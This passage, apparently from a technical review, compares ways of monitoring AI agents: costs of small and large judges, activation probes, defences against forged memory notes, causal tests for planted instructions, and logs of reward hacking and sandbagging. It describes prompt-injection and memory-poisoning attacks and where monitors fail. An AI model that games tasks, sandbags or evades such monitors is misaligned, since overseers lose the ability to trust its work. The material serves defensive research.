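$$s=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}.$$

The judges learned to reproduce the probabilities that a much larger model, Kimi K3, gave for the same runs. On a high-end GPU, the 4B judge took 48 milliseconds for a typical run. The models that Ferrao and Kumar started from took about ten times as long when they wrote a rationale before the score.

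Across six benchmarks, the 27B Gleipnir judge matched the best monitor that writes a rationale, at 1/229 of the cost. However, both Gleipnir judges missed many attacks designed to evade monitors, as did other cheap monitors. Both judges also read only the agent's messages, actions and tool results, not its private reasoning. The saving in time should carry over to a judge of reasoning, but the accuracy may not. Neither judge explains what went wrong to the person who receives the alarm.

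The table applies Ferrao and Kumar's prices to the 40-step example. It gives the cost of reading 1,000 such runs without caching, either on a GPU rented by the hour or through a commercial service.

| Judge | Price per million tokens | One reading per run | Rereading at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, rented GPU | $0.011 | $0.22 | $4.43 |
| 4B, commercial service | $0.030 | $0.60 | $12.30 |
| 27B, rented GPU | $0.044 | $0.87 | $17.92 |
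| 27B, commercial service | $0.195 | $3.90 | $79.95 |

A 27B judge that reads each run once costs less than a 4B judge that rereads everything at every step, so a developer who can wait until the end of a run may be able to afford a better judge.

Judging on the rented GPU is cheap partly because the judges run at lower numerical precision. The 27B judge lost no accuracy from this, but the 4B judge scored 0.034 lower on average (on a scale where 1 is perfect), even after extra training to compensate.

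### Is a local judge cheaper?

The rented-GPU prices apply only if the GPU always has a run to check. Ferrao and Kumar paid $7.99 an hour, or about $192 a day. At their measured speed, the 4B judge could read 1,000 of the example runs in under two minutes. A developer who needed only those 1,000 checks a day but kept the GPU all day would pay about 19 cents per run, while the commercial service would charge 0.06 cents. Local judging saves money mainly for developers who have a lot of traffic or already own a GPU.

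Small judges don't need unusual hardware. Guo and colleagues ran TraceGuard's judges, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters, on single GPUs that included the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Each judge used about 24 to 25 gigabytes of memory. Memory use barely varied with the judge's size, so most of it was probably working memory that the software reserves in advance.

Privacy will matter more than price to some developers. Guo and colleagues argue that sending traces to a cloud judge gives another company access to sensitive reasoning, which could be a serious problem in finance or healthcare. The travel agent's trace might include the manager's card number and plans. But if the agent already runs on a cloud provider's model, using a judge from the same provider doesn't reveal the trace to anyone new.

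### How long does the agent have to wait?

TraceGuard's small judges produced their first token after 28 to 43 milliseconds on average. GPT-5.6-Terra took 622 milliseconds through a cloud service, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took 778.

The first token is not the verdict. TraceGuard writes an explanation and a label for every step, and gives its overall verdict at the end. If the audit has $N$ tokens and the judge writes $v$ tokens per second, the verdict arrives after about

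$$t_{\text{first}}+\frac{N}{v}.$$

The study doesn't report the length of the audits or the speed of a single one, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. If each of the seven steps takes 50 tokens and the verdict takes another 50, an audit is 400 tokens long. When running a single audit, the GPU normally has to read nearly all of the model's weights to write each token, and the 4B judge's weights take up about 8 gigabytes. An H100, a high-end server GPU, can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so the judge could write at most about 420 tokens per second. The verdict would then take at least about one second, roughly 25 times as long as the first token. On the cheaper L40S, which reads about 860 gigabytes per second, it would take at least nearly four seconds.

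Guo and colleagues report a throughput of 5,315 tokens per second for the 4B judge on an H100. That is far above the limit for a single audit, so it probably combines many audits running at once. Throughput matters for checking a large archive of traces, but it doesn't show how long an agent will wait for its own verdict. Sharing a GPU can make that wait much longer. When Ferrao and Kumar sent their judges eight requests at once, throughput rose by only 5% to 13%, and the wait for each request was about nine times as long.

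If an agent waits two seconds for a judge's verdict before each of 40 actions, the waiting adds 80 seconds to the run. At 48 milliseconds per verdict, it adds about two seconds.

The Reasoning Safety Monitor avoids some of the delay that judging adds by checking each step while the model writes the next one. Wang and colleagues timed runs with and without the monitor.

| Type of run | Time with monitor ÷ time without |
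|---|---|
| School mathematics, no attack | 0.86 |
| BadChain (corrupted examples) | 1.04 |
| Planted wrong answer | 0.66 |
| OverThink (misleading text that prolongs reasoning) | 0.28 |
| Deadlock (endless repetition) | 0.01 |

Under the Deadlock attack, the monitor cut the average time from 428 seconds to under four. A ratio below 1 means that the monitor stopped some runs early, since a judge can't make a model reason faster. Early stopping probably also explains the 0.86 for ordinary mathematics. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got 24% of these questions wrong without a monitor, so the monitor had many mistakes to interrupt. The 0.86 therefore doesn't measure the delay on runs whose reasoning is sound throughout. That delay could well exceed the 4% average increase under BadChain, which occurred even though the monitor stopped nearly every successful attack.

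These ratios also leave out the cost of the judge's own tokens. An agent about to send a payment can't benefit much from parallel checking, because it has to wait for the verdict on its last step before acting.

### What different detectors cost per check

Liang and colleagues compared the price and speed of several detectors on the same data. These detectors inspect text arriving from outside rather than the agent's reasoning, but the practical choice is similar. The detector CAITLYN first applies rules that are free to run, then calls a language model twice in parallel, and each call returns a one-line verdict.

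| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, SafeClawBench | Time per check | Fee per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 0% | 0% | under 0.001 s | none |
| Small trained classifier | 96% | 15% | 0.05–0.07 s | none |
| Prompted judge | 100% | 50% | 3.7–5.0 s | $0.68–0.83 |
| CAITLYN | 100% | 64% | 2.1–2.5 s | $0.31–0.36 |

The small classifier was over 50 times faster than the prompted judge and nearly as good on AgentDojo, but it missed most of the attacks in SafeClawBench, which come in the user's prompt. Testing it on AgentDojo alone would not have revealed this weakness. CAITLYN wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless inputs, while the other three flagged none.

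These prices and speeds vary between tests. In another of Liang and colleagues' tests, the same CAITLYN set-up took 5.2 seconds and cost $1.00 per 1,000 checks. They attribute the extra time to heavier load at the provider. CAITLYN caught 82% of the SafeClawBench attacks in that test.

Liang and colleagues then tried nine models, using each as both the agent and CAITLYN's judge. The cost per case ranged from $0.0002 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to $0.084 for Claude Fable 5, more than 400 times as much. Attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time with the cheapest model and never with the most expensive. But they also never succeeded with GLM-5.3, which cost $0.0035 per case. Because the agent changed along with the judge, we can't tell from this test how much of the protection came from the judge.

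Caldwell and colleagues held the agents' runs fixed and varied only the judge. The open-weight GLM-5.2 had the highest F1 of the eight models, 0.66, while the best proprietary judge reached 0.60 at about three times the cost per call. Individual experts would score about 0.78 by the same measure, higher than any of the eight models.

### Passing cases from a small judge to a large one

A developer doesn't have to choose one judge for everything. A small judge can read every run and pass only the suspicious ones to a large judge, which makes the final decision. If the small judge costs $c_1$ per run, the large one costs $c_2$, and the small judge passes on a share $q$ of runs, the expected cost per run is

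$$c_1+q\,c_2.$$

The system catches a faulty run only if the small judge passes it on and the large judge then flags it. Its recall is therefore

$$r_1 r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the small judge's recall and $r_2$ is the large judge's recall on the faulty runs that it receives. A small judge with a recall of 0.95 and a large one with 0.90 give 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is lower than either. The developer has to measure $r_2$ on the runs passed on, because these differ from ordinary runs. They may contain the more obvious faults, for example, which would make $r_2$ higher than the large judge's usual recall.

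Having a large judge recheck the runs a small judge flags lowers recall but greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty, the small judge wrongly flags 10% of sound runs, and the large judge wrongly flags 3% of the sound runs it receives. The small judge alone would raise 990 false alarms, and the recheck would leave about 30.

| | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Precision |
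|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge alone | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| Small judge, then large judge | 85 or 86 | 30 | 74% |

The small judge sends 1,085 runs to the large judge, so $q$ is about 0.11. If the large judge costs 20 times as much per run, the two-stage system costs about 3.2 times as much as the small judge alone, and about a sixth as much as using the large judge on every run.

If the small judge confidently clears a faulty run, that run never reaches the large judge, so the large judge can't correct the mistake. Attackers can exploit this. In TraceGuard's later tests, an adversary who saw only the verdicts got past the trained 4B judge within 20 attempts on 26.7% of the traces the judge had originally caught. If the judge's recall was 0.95 before the attack, it would fall to about 0.70, and the system's recall to about 0.63. The small judges that accepted an agent's excuses in Howe and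 Carroll's experiment would also make poor first judges, because the runs they wrongly cleared would never reach the large judge.

In another arrangement, the first stage settles the cases it is sure about and passes on the rest. If it flags a share $a$ of faulty cases and passes on a share $b$, of which the second stage catches a share $r_2$, recall becomes $a+b\,r_2$. *StepShield* (2026) reports costs for a system of this kind, in which free rules run first and a judge checks the remaining steps at $0.0003 each. The rules settled 74.2% of steps, which reduced the cost of 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08.

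The 74.2% measures how often the rules were confident, not how often they were right. When the rate of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps passed to the judge rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. If that share is a weighted average of rogue and normal cases, the rules passed on only about a third of the rogue ones, and the judge could not correct any mistakes the rules made on the other two-thirds.

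CAITLYN's rules are more cautious, because they can flag an input but can't clear it, so everything they don't flag goes to the language model. This prevents the rules from wrongly clearing an input, but it saves little money when most inputs are harmless, as Liang and colleagues expect.

A developer could test the small judge by planting known faults among the runs. This would be much faster than sending a random sample of the cleared runs to the large judge to look for misses. In the worked example, only 5 of 8,915 cleared runs are faulty, so a 2% sample would usually contain none. For actions that the agent can't undo, such as a large payment, it is safer to use the large judge whatever the small one decides.

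### A case where the cheaper judge did better

A large judge can also be confidently wrong. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks. A judge and a set of visible tests scored the solutions, and the best two from each round became the starting point for the next. Hidden tests checked whether the solutions worked. The study covers judges of code, but a judge of reasoning could likewise make the same mistake as the agent it evaluates.

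One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. Many solutions also merged intervals that do neither, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 90 of 96 solutions in one run and 93 of 96 in another got a high score but failed the hidden tests. Opus found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. With the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only 4 of 96 solutions got a high score but failed the hidden tests.

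Gozel then asked both judges to solve the tasks themselves, three times each. Haiku solved the interval task every time and Opus only once. Some of Opus's own solutions contained a version of the same mistake, which may explain why it accepted the error. The test cost about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus.

The evidence is thin because Gozel ran the experiment with Haiku only once, and each round of solutions built on the last, so the 90 failures are largely one error that the search kept reusing. Three attempts are also too few to compare the models reliably. A model that solves a task two-thirds of the time would succeed in all three attempts 30% of the time and in at most one 26% of the time. Twenty attempts per task would cost only about 20 pence for Haiku and £1 for Opus.

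The study's main subject is a defence called commit-first judging. The judge writes its own answer before it sees the candidate, and accepts the candidate only if the two match. On the interval task, this reduced wrongly accepted solutions to zero in both runs with Opus.

On a task about reading durations from text, the same defence increased the number of highly scored but faulty solutions, from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75. Opus's own answer accepted badly formed durations, so the search moved towards solutions with the same fault. Neither judge had solved this task in any of its three attempts. False answer keys misled judges in much the same way in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, but in the durations task the judge supplied the false key itself.

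To test candidate judges for an agent, a developer could collect past tasks with known outcomes and ask each judge to do them. A judge for the travel agent would get the manager's request and the list of hotels, then choose a room before seeing the agent's reasoning. This works less well when a task has many acceptable answers. A judge that passes may still miss a bad argument, so it also needs testing on faulty traces.

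### Choosing a size

The choice depends on what mistakes cost as well as on what the judge costs. Let $p$ be the share of runs that are faulty, $D$ the damage from a missed fault and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Write $r$, $f$ and $c$ for a judge's recall, false-positive rate and cost per run, with $L$ for the large judge and $S$ for the small one. The large judge is worth its price if

$$p\,(r_L-r_S)\,D+(1-p)(f_S-f_L)\,F > c_L-c_S.$$

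Suppose that 1% of runs are faulty, a missed fault costs $50, and a false alarm costs $1 of someone's time. The large judge has a recall of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 3%, while the small judge has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10%. Compared with the small judge, the large one saves 8.4 cents per run, 1.5 cents from fewer missed faults and 6.9 cents from fewer false alarms. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, reading the 40-step run once costs 4 cents, so the large judge is worth using. Rereading the run at every step without caching costs 82 cents, which is more than it saves. But if a missed fault costs $5,000, the saving rises to about $1.57 per run, which is enough to cover rereading at every step.

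A small judge is the better choice when the checks are frequent and similar, when the developer has tested it on that kind of work, and when an agent can't wait several seconds for each verdict. It also suits developers who can't send traces to another company. It is a reasonable first stage if a stronger judge reviews its flags and nobody is likely to probe it for weaknesses.

A large judge is worth paying for when the subject is unfamiliar, the runs are long or an attacker may be adapting to the judge. It is also worth paying for when the developer needs to catch a hijack early, because small judges often miss the first signs. A large judge helps in these cases only if it understands the task. If neither judge can solve the task, the developer needs evidence from outside both models, such as a test of the agent's code or the hotel's actual refund terms.

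## Which other methods detect bad reasoning, and when are they better?

Other methods work better than a judge when the best evidence of a fault is outside the reasoning text. A log can show that a safety check never ran, and rerunning an agent with part of its input removed can show what it was responding to. Neither method requires weighing the agent's arguments. But these methods need access that many developers don't have, and researchers have mostly tested each one on the fault it was built to find.

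Li and colleagues sort what an overseer can see into four tiers: the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information. A judge of reasoning usually works from the second or third tier. A probe needs access to the first, so in practice the developer has to run the model or have made it. Records of tool calls fall outside these tiers because they show what the agent did, not how it reasoned.

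### Probes on a model's activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To train a probe, researchers run the model on many examples whose labels they know, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit a simple classifier to them. A linear probe computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute $h$ anyway, so each check costs very little.

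In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect motivated reasoning in three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions without a hint, then with a hint pointing to each option in turn. They labelled a run "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it had also chosen that option without the hint. For two of the three kinds of hint, they left out traces that mentioned the hint. The remaining motivated and aligned traces are hard to tell apart by reading, since both argue for the hinted answer.

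For comparison, GPT-5-nano judged the same runs, given the full prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as this judge. A probe applied after the reasoning did clearly better on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and slightly better on Llama-3.1-8B. The early probes also distinguished motivated runs from all the others, including those where the model later resisted the hint, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82.

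Another experiment suggests that the later probes were using information about the hint. On one set of questions, a probe identified the option the hint favoured with 99% accuracy at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Accuracy fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% towards the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it settles on an answer, even when its text never mentions the hint.

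GPT-5-nano is a small, cheap judge, though, and a stronger one might close some of the gap. To separate motivated from aligned runs, a judge has to estimate what the model would have answered without the hint. A judge that can solve the question has good evidence for this estimate, because a model that usually gets such questions right probably wouldn't have picked a wrong option without the hint.

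The larger doubt is whether the probes would work on other data. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained and tested each probe on the same model, question dataset and kind of hint, changing only the individual questions. They say the method still needs testing on more general tasks and subtler influences. *SIFT* (2026) similarly objects that detectors trained on an earlier benchmark of annotated traces were accurate on new examples of the same kind but were not tested on different kinds. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), activation probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations, and much of an agent's work involves both.

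A successful probe also doesn't show that a trace is faithful. Li and colleagues fed a model its own reasoning about security flaws and found that probes could tell which steps the reasoning contained, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98. Classifiers given only the text did about as well. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was no greater on the model's own reasoning than on another model's, so the probes may only have detected what the model was reading.

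Changing a model's activations is a better test of cause than reading them with a probe. When Li and colleagues removed the component that their probe used to detect one reasoning step, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random components changed it in 5 to 11 cases. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is evidence about what produced the verdict, unlike the probe's accuracy.

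A probe is worth trying when the developer controls the model and has many labelled examples of a particular hidden influence. Without such examples, a judge is easier to adapt, because changing its instructions takes minutes.

### When the agent's own notes are false

An agent that keeps notes between sessions may skip a safety check if its notes record that it has already done the check. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, built an attack that exploits this. One of their agents is supposed to validate hospital records before importing them. The attacker, who can write to the agent's memory, adds notes recording that an earlier system validated this source, then adds more notes that cite the first ones as precedent.

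The attack used three initial notes and ten rounds of additions, and it succeeded in all 50 trials against the hospital agent on each of three models. It succeeded in about half of the trials against a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. As with the false note about Hotel A, a judge would find little wrong with the later reasoning.

The same researchers' defence, SENTINEL, screens notes in five layers:

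1. A keyword filter rejects words such as "skip" and "bypass".
2. An origin label treats notes from the system or the agent as trusted, tool output as less trusted and unknown sources as poisoned.
3. A threshold rejects notes whose label is too untrusted.
4. A second filter looks for more suspicious phrases and computes a risk score from the label.
5. The Reasoning Guard looks for five signs of forgery. These are an outside source writing like an internal log, a claim of more past runs than the memory holds, a high density of stock phrases such as "established pattern", an implausibly perfect record, and a formulaic opening.

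The guard adds up to 0.2 to a note's score for each of the five signs and rejects the note if it scores above 0.5, so a rejected note must show at least three signs. Screening takes less than a millisecond per note. The guard cut the attack's success rate to zero on the hospital and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 genuine notes.

The fifth layer provided nearly all the protection. Without it, the attack on the hospital agent succeeded every time. The origin labels didn't help because the attacker had marked the forged notes as the agent's own.

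A guard that looks for particular wording stops working once an attacker rephrases the note. Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that their guard gave little protection against attackers who knew its patterns. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, confirmed this with their own version of the guard. Reworded notes fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 98% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 44%, and adding the guard made essentially no difference. Llama, the weaker model, was probably fooled less often only because it often missed the implication that someone had already done the check.

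### Checking the claim against a log

Rahman and Kim's alternative, also called Proof-of-Execution Memory, ignores the wording of the notes. Whenever a safety step actually runs, the trusted code that carries out the agent's actions adds an entry to a separate log. The entry ends with a code:

$$m_i=\text{HMAC}_k(a_i\,\|\,x_i\,\|\,s_i\,\|\,m_{i-1}).$$

Here $a_i$ is the action, $x_i$ is what it was applied to, $s_i$ is the step number, $m_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's code, and $\|$ joins them. HMAC is a standard cryptographic function, and nobody can produce the right code without the secret key $k$. If an outsider inserts or alters an entry, the codes no longer match.

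Suppose the hospital agent decides to skip validating source X01 because a forged note lists the check as done. The software confirms that the log is intact, then looks in it for a validation of X01. If it finds only a validation of X02, it runs the missing check anyway.

Rahman and Kim tested this on three models in three scenarios: importing medical records, answering questions and making purchases. For each model, the log stopped all 300 attacks with reworded notes and all 180 with the original wording. It never blocked a skip that a real check justified. It also blocked an attempt to forge a log entry, an appeal to a check on a different source, and a note claiming that the source was exempt.

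These perfect scores largely follow from the design, because the software overrides every unsupported skip no matter how easily the model is misled. An agent that repeated every check would be equally safe, but the log lets the agent safely skip the checks it has already done.

The test was also difficult for SENTINEL, which wrongly flagged a third of the legitimate skips, although it had raised no false alarms in its own study. Rahman and Kim used three styles of genuine note and worded one of them to resemble a forgery.

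Looking up a claim took 15 microseconds in a log of 10 entries and 1.46 milliseconds in a log of 1,000. The longer lookup took about 0.12% as long as one GPT-4o-mini call. The software rechecks the whole log at every lookup, so a lookup takes 150 milliseconds with 100,000 entries. It could avoid most of the rechecking by storing the last entry it had verified. These timings are for a log held in working memory, and permanent storage would make lookups slower.

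The log protects only the decisions a developer has connected to it. A check also counts forever unless the developer sets an expiry date, which matters if the data can change.

Above all, the log can't show why the agent acted. A travel agent that compares refund terms and one that always books the first hotel on the list can leave the same entries, a search followed by a booking. The log also wouldn't show that the note saying the manager always insists on Hotel A is false, unless the developer had recorded the manager's real instructions too.

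### Removing part of the input

A causal test directly investigates why an agent acts by changing what it sees and checking whether its action changes. For example, a developer can shuffle the travel agent's list of three hotels. An agent that chooses on merit should book Hotel C every time, while one that always takes the top hotel has only a 1 in 27 chance (about 4%) of booking Hotel C in all three shuffled runs. The test takes three extra runs, but the developer has to suspect beforehand that the order of the list matters.

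Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, automated a test of this kind for planted instructions. It runs when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or writing a file. The system treats the user's request and each tool result as separate pieces of input. For each piece $X$, it measures how much less likely the proposed action $Y$ becomes when that piece is missing:

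$$\bar\Delta_X=\frac{\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)}{|Y|}.$$

$C$ is everything the agent has read, and $|Y|$ is the length of the proposed output in tokens. By default, the system flags any tool result that scores higher than the user's request. In an invented example, the travel agent proposes two actions, each 20 tokens long.

| Proposed action | Log-probability with everything | Without the manager's request | Without the hotel page | Score of the request | Score of the page |
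|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the card number to a "booking partner" | −10 | −12 | −50 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Book Hotel C | −8 | −48 | −32 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The email depends almost entirely on the hotel page, so the system flags the page. A language model then removes any instructions from the page and keeps the facts. The system also substitutes a placeholder for the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the page, and the agent chooses its action again.

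Masking the reasoning matters because the agent may already have accepted the planted instruction. In one banking run, an agent reasoned that it must send money to unlock a file, and it later sent the money even though the cleaned file no longer contained the instruction. Without masking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Each test requires two scorings plus one for every tool result. Many commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities, so Kim and colleagues used the smaller open-weight model Gemma-3-12B instead. It scores all the versions in one batch without generating text. This takes little compute if the agent has read a few short results. But if the 40-step run from the cost example had one tool result per step and ended in a payment, checking the payment would take 42 scorings and over 800,000 tokens. A live judge that reread everything after every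 step would read about half as many tokens over the whole run.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with three styles of attack. The table gives the highest success rate among the three.

| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, defended | Time on ordinary tasks, relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
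| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% | 0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0% | 0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.9% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

The protection is strong, but the two better agents completed 6 to 7 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks, possibly because legitimate actions also depend on tool results. The name "Hotel C" appears only on the hotel page, so in a real run the page might score higher than the manager's request even for an honest booking. Cleaning the page does less harm than blocking the booking, but it can still remove something useful.

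The scores also measure what influences the stand-in, which may differ from what influences the agent. In the tests, stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters worked nearly perfectly, while smaller ones missed more attacks.

An attacker could try to spread an instruction across several tool results so that none scores highly. Kim and colleagues think this is hard to do in ordinary language, because some passage usually has to trigger the action. Repeating the instruction on two pages might be easier. If the system removed either page, the agent would still see the instruction on the other, so both could get low scores. Removing groups of results together would address this but require more scoring.

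### Measuring how the agent reasons

Some attacks contain neither an instruction nor a false statement. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer* (Zhou and Wang, 2025), a language model rewrote documents in a hesitant or overconfident tone without changing the facts. A hesitant version of a film director's biography gave the right birth date but described the documentation as "fragmentary". GPT-4.1 agents that read such documents used 104% to 194% more tokens, depending on the agent's design, with almost no loss of accuracy. Overconfident documents made Qwen3-32B agents check less, and their accuracy on a fact-checking task fell by 16 or 17 percentage points.

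Zhou and Wang's monitor, RSP-M, follows three numbers during a run, which together form a "reasoning style vector":

- Verification measures how similar the latest search is to the average of the earlier ones. With $c$ as the cosine similarity between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), the score is $(c+1)/2$.
- Self-confidence is the number of words like "definitely" divided by the total number of such words and words like "maybe".
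- Attention measures how closely related the names in the agent's reasoning are. It falls when the agent drifts to side topics.

Suppose the travel agent searches for Hotel C's refund terms for the fifth time. If the cosine similarity is 0.9, verification is 0.95. If its reasoning contains one "definitely" and four "maybes", self-confidence is 0.2. High verification with persistently low self-confidence suggests the agent is stuck. When a question is merely hard, self-confidence tends to rise and fall as the agent finds clues.

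RSP-M detected poisoned runs with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.76 for a Gemini 2.5 judge and 0.72 for counting steps. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the poisoned runs, RSP-M wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound runs, while the judge flagged 31.5%. According to Zhou and Wang, the judge often misclassified hesitation as thoroughness.

This evidence is promising but thin. The judge only had to answer whether the agent was stuck in an unnecessary loop, and a more detailed prompt might have helped it. The study doesn't report how many traces the comparison used, and its appendix still says implementation details will come "once the experiments are finalized". Zhou and Wang also didn't test an attacker who tries to keep the three numbers normal.

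RSP-M also needs the raw trace. Li and colleagues point out that a provider's summary may remove hedging, which the confidence score counts. The method can miss a bad argument written in a normal style. A calm, focused trace with ordinary scores could still contain the false claim that hotels usually refund people who ask.

### Tracing an attack afterwards

After someone notices a harmful action, the task is to find what caused it and what else the attacker did. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. A hidden instruction on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, read the user's email, verify the repository account and clear its own working memory. The agent does this between the steps the user wanted. An investigator who notices only the cleared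 memory also needs to find the access key, but the two actions share no data that would link them.

AgentTracer uses the agent's reasoning to link its tool calls. For each decision stated in the trace, a language model extracts the information the agent relied on, what it meant to do and what it expected to obtain. The system keeps the decision only if it matches a tool call that succeeded. It then builds a graph that connects the result of each call to the decision behind the next.

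The system also works out what the user's request permits, including supporting steps such as finding a file before sending it. It checks each call's action, target and any conditions against those permissions. Starting from the harmful call, it traces back through the unauthorised calls. If they lead to external text, it reports that text as the source of the attack.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks hidden among the logs of 1,800 ordinary requests with 9,000 tool calls. In 94.2% of cases, it found the exact log line where the attack entered. On average, 93.6% of the calls it attributed to an attack were part of that attack. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point in 94% of cases, while Codex, a general coding agent, found it in 70%.

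When Yao and colleagues replaced the structured permission check with a language model's direct opinion on whether each step departed from the user's intent, accuracy at finding the entry point fell from 91% to 64%. Both versions used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the drop came from removing the structure. A prompted judge might be more accurate if it first had to write out what the request permits.

The permission check wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%) in runs without an attack. A wrong flag has limited effect because AgentTracer reports an attack only if a chain of flagged links connects the harmful action to outside text.

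AgentTracer needs intact logs and written reasoning. When Yao and colleagues linked calls by their order in time instead of by the stated decisions, accuracy fell to 74%. Matching a decision to a real call confirms only that the call happened, so the stated reason for it may still be false. In the prompt-injection replays described earlier, one agent changed a password without mentioning it in its reasoning, so AgentTracer would have had no stated decision to connect that change to the planted text.

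### The methods compared

The costs in this table come from different tests and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Access needed | Faults it can detect | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Reasoning, ideally with the request, actions and results | Visible errors, planted goals, admitted motives | One or more model calls, often taking seconds | Influences that the trace omits |
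| Small trained judge | The same, plus labelled traces for training | Faults like those in its training data | Cheap per check, after training | Unfamiliar subjects and attackers who adapt |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Hidden influences like those in its training data | Very little per check, after training | Changed data |
| SENTINEL | Notes before they enter memory | Forged notes with familiar wording | Under 1 millisecond per note | Reworded notes |
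| Proof-of-Execution Memory | Control of the code that carries out actions | False claims that a safety step ran | 15 microseconds to 1.5 milliseconds, for 10 to 1,000 entries | Why the agent acted |
| CausalArmor | Separate pieces of input and a model that gives probabilities | Risky actions driven by outside text | Two scorings plus one per tool result | Influence spread over several texts |
| RSP-M | Raw reasoning and search queries | Looping or hasty reasoning | Word counts and embeddings | Bad arguments in a normal style |
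| AgentTracer | Full logs with reasoning, and a known harmful action | The source and steps of an attack | Model calls for each investigation | Causes that the trace omits |

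## What happens when judges read the logs of working agents?

Judges find most of the open cheating in agents' logs, but most of their alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare. Staff who have too many logs to read also have to rely on the judges' interpretations, which are harder to check than a simple flag.

### How many alarms are false?

Suppose that 2% of a developer's 8,600 logged sessions contain a fault. A judge with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag about 163 of the 172 faulty sessions and 421 of the 8,428 sound ones. Its precision would be 28%, so nearly three in four flagged sessions would be sound. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision rises sharply as faults become more common.

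| Share of sessions with a fault | Faulty sessions flagged | Sound sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 817 | 387 | 68% |
| 2% | 163 | 421 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 430 | 2% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. At a 2% fault rate, a judge that caught every faulty session would still have a precision of 29%. The judge would need a false-positive rate of about 1.9% for half of its alarms to be right, and about 0.2% for 90% to be right.

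Even at 28%, the judge saves a lot of work. If a person needs 15 minutes to check a session, checking the 584 alarms would take 146 hours, while checking every session would take 2,150.

### How well do judges do on labelled logs?

METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR tested prompted judges on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed. It looked mainly at reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by breaking or ignoring the task's rules, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does badly.

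In 103 reward-hacking runs, agents cheated without being told to. One agent was supposed to speed up a script that trains a model, but it handed in the untrained model.

Most of the sandbagging cases are constructed. METR found no severe natural examples, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse certain kinds of work or otherwise hold back, which produced 1,505 runs. The reasoning often mentioned these instructions, so METR had another model remove those mentions. For example, "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR put the other traces through the same editing step so that judges could not learn to detect sandbagging by spotting edited text.

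In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table gives the best judges' recall at a false-positive rate of 5%. METR had estimated that this was about the highest rate its staff could handle while evaluating a new model.

| Fault | Source of the cases | METR, 2025 | Hall and Thompson, 2026 |
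|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Natural | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | Mostly instructed and edited | 78% | Around 80% |

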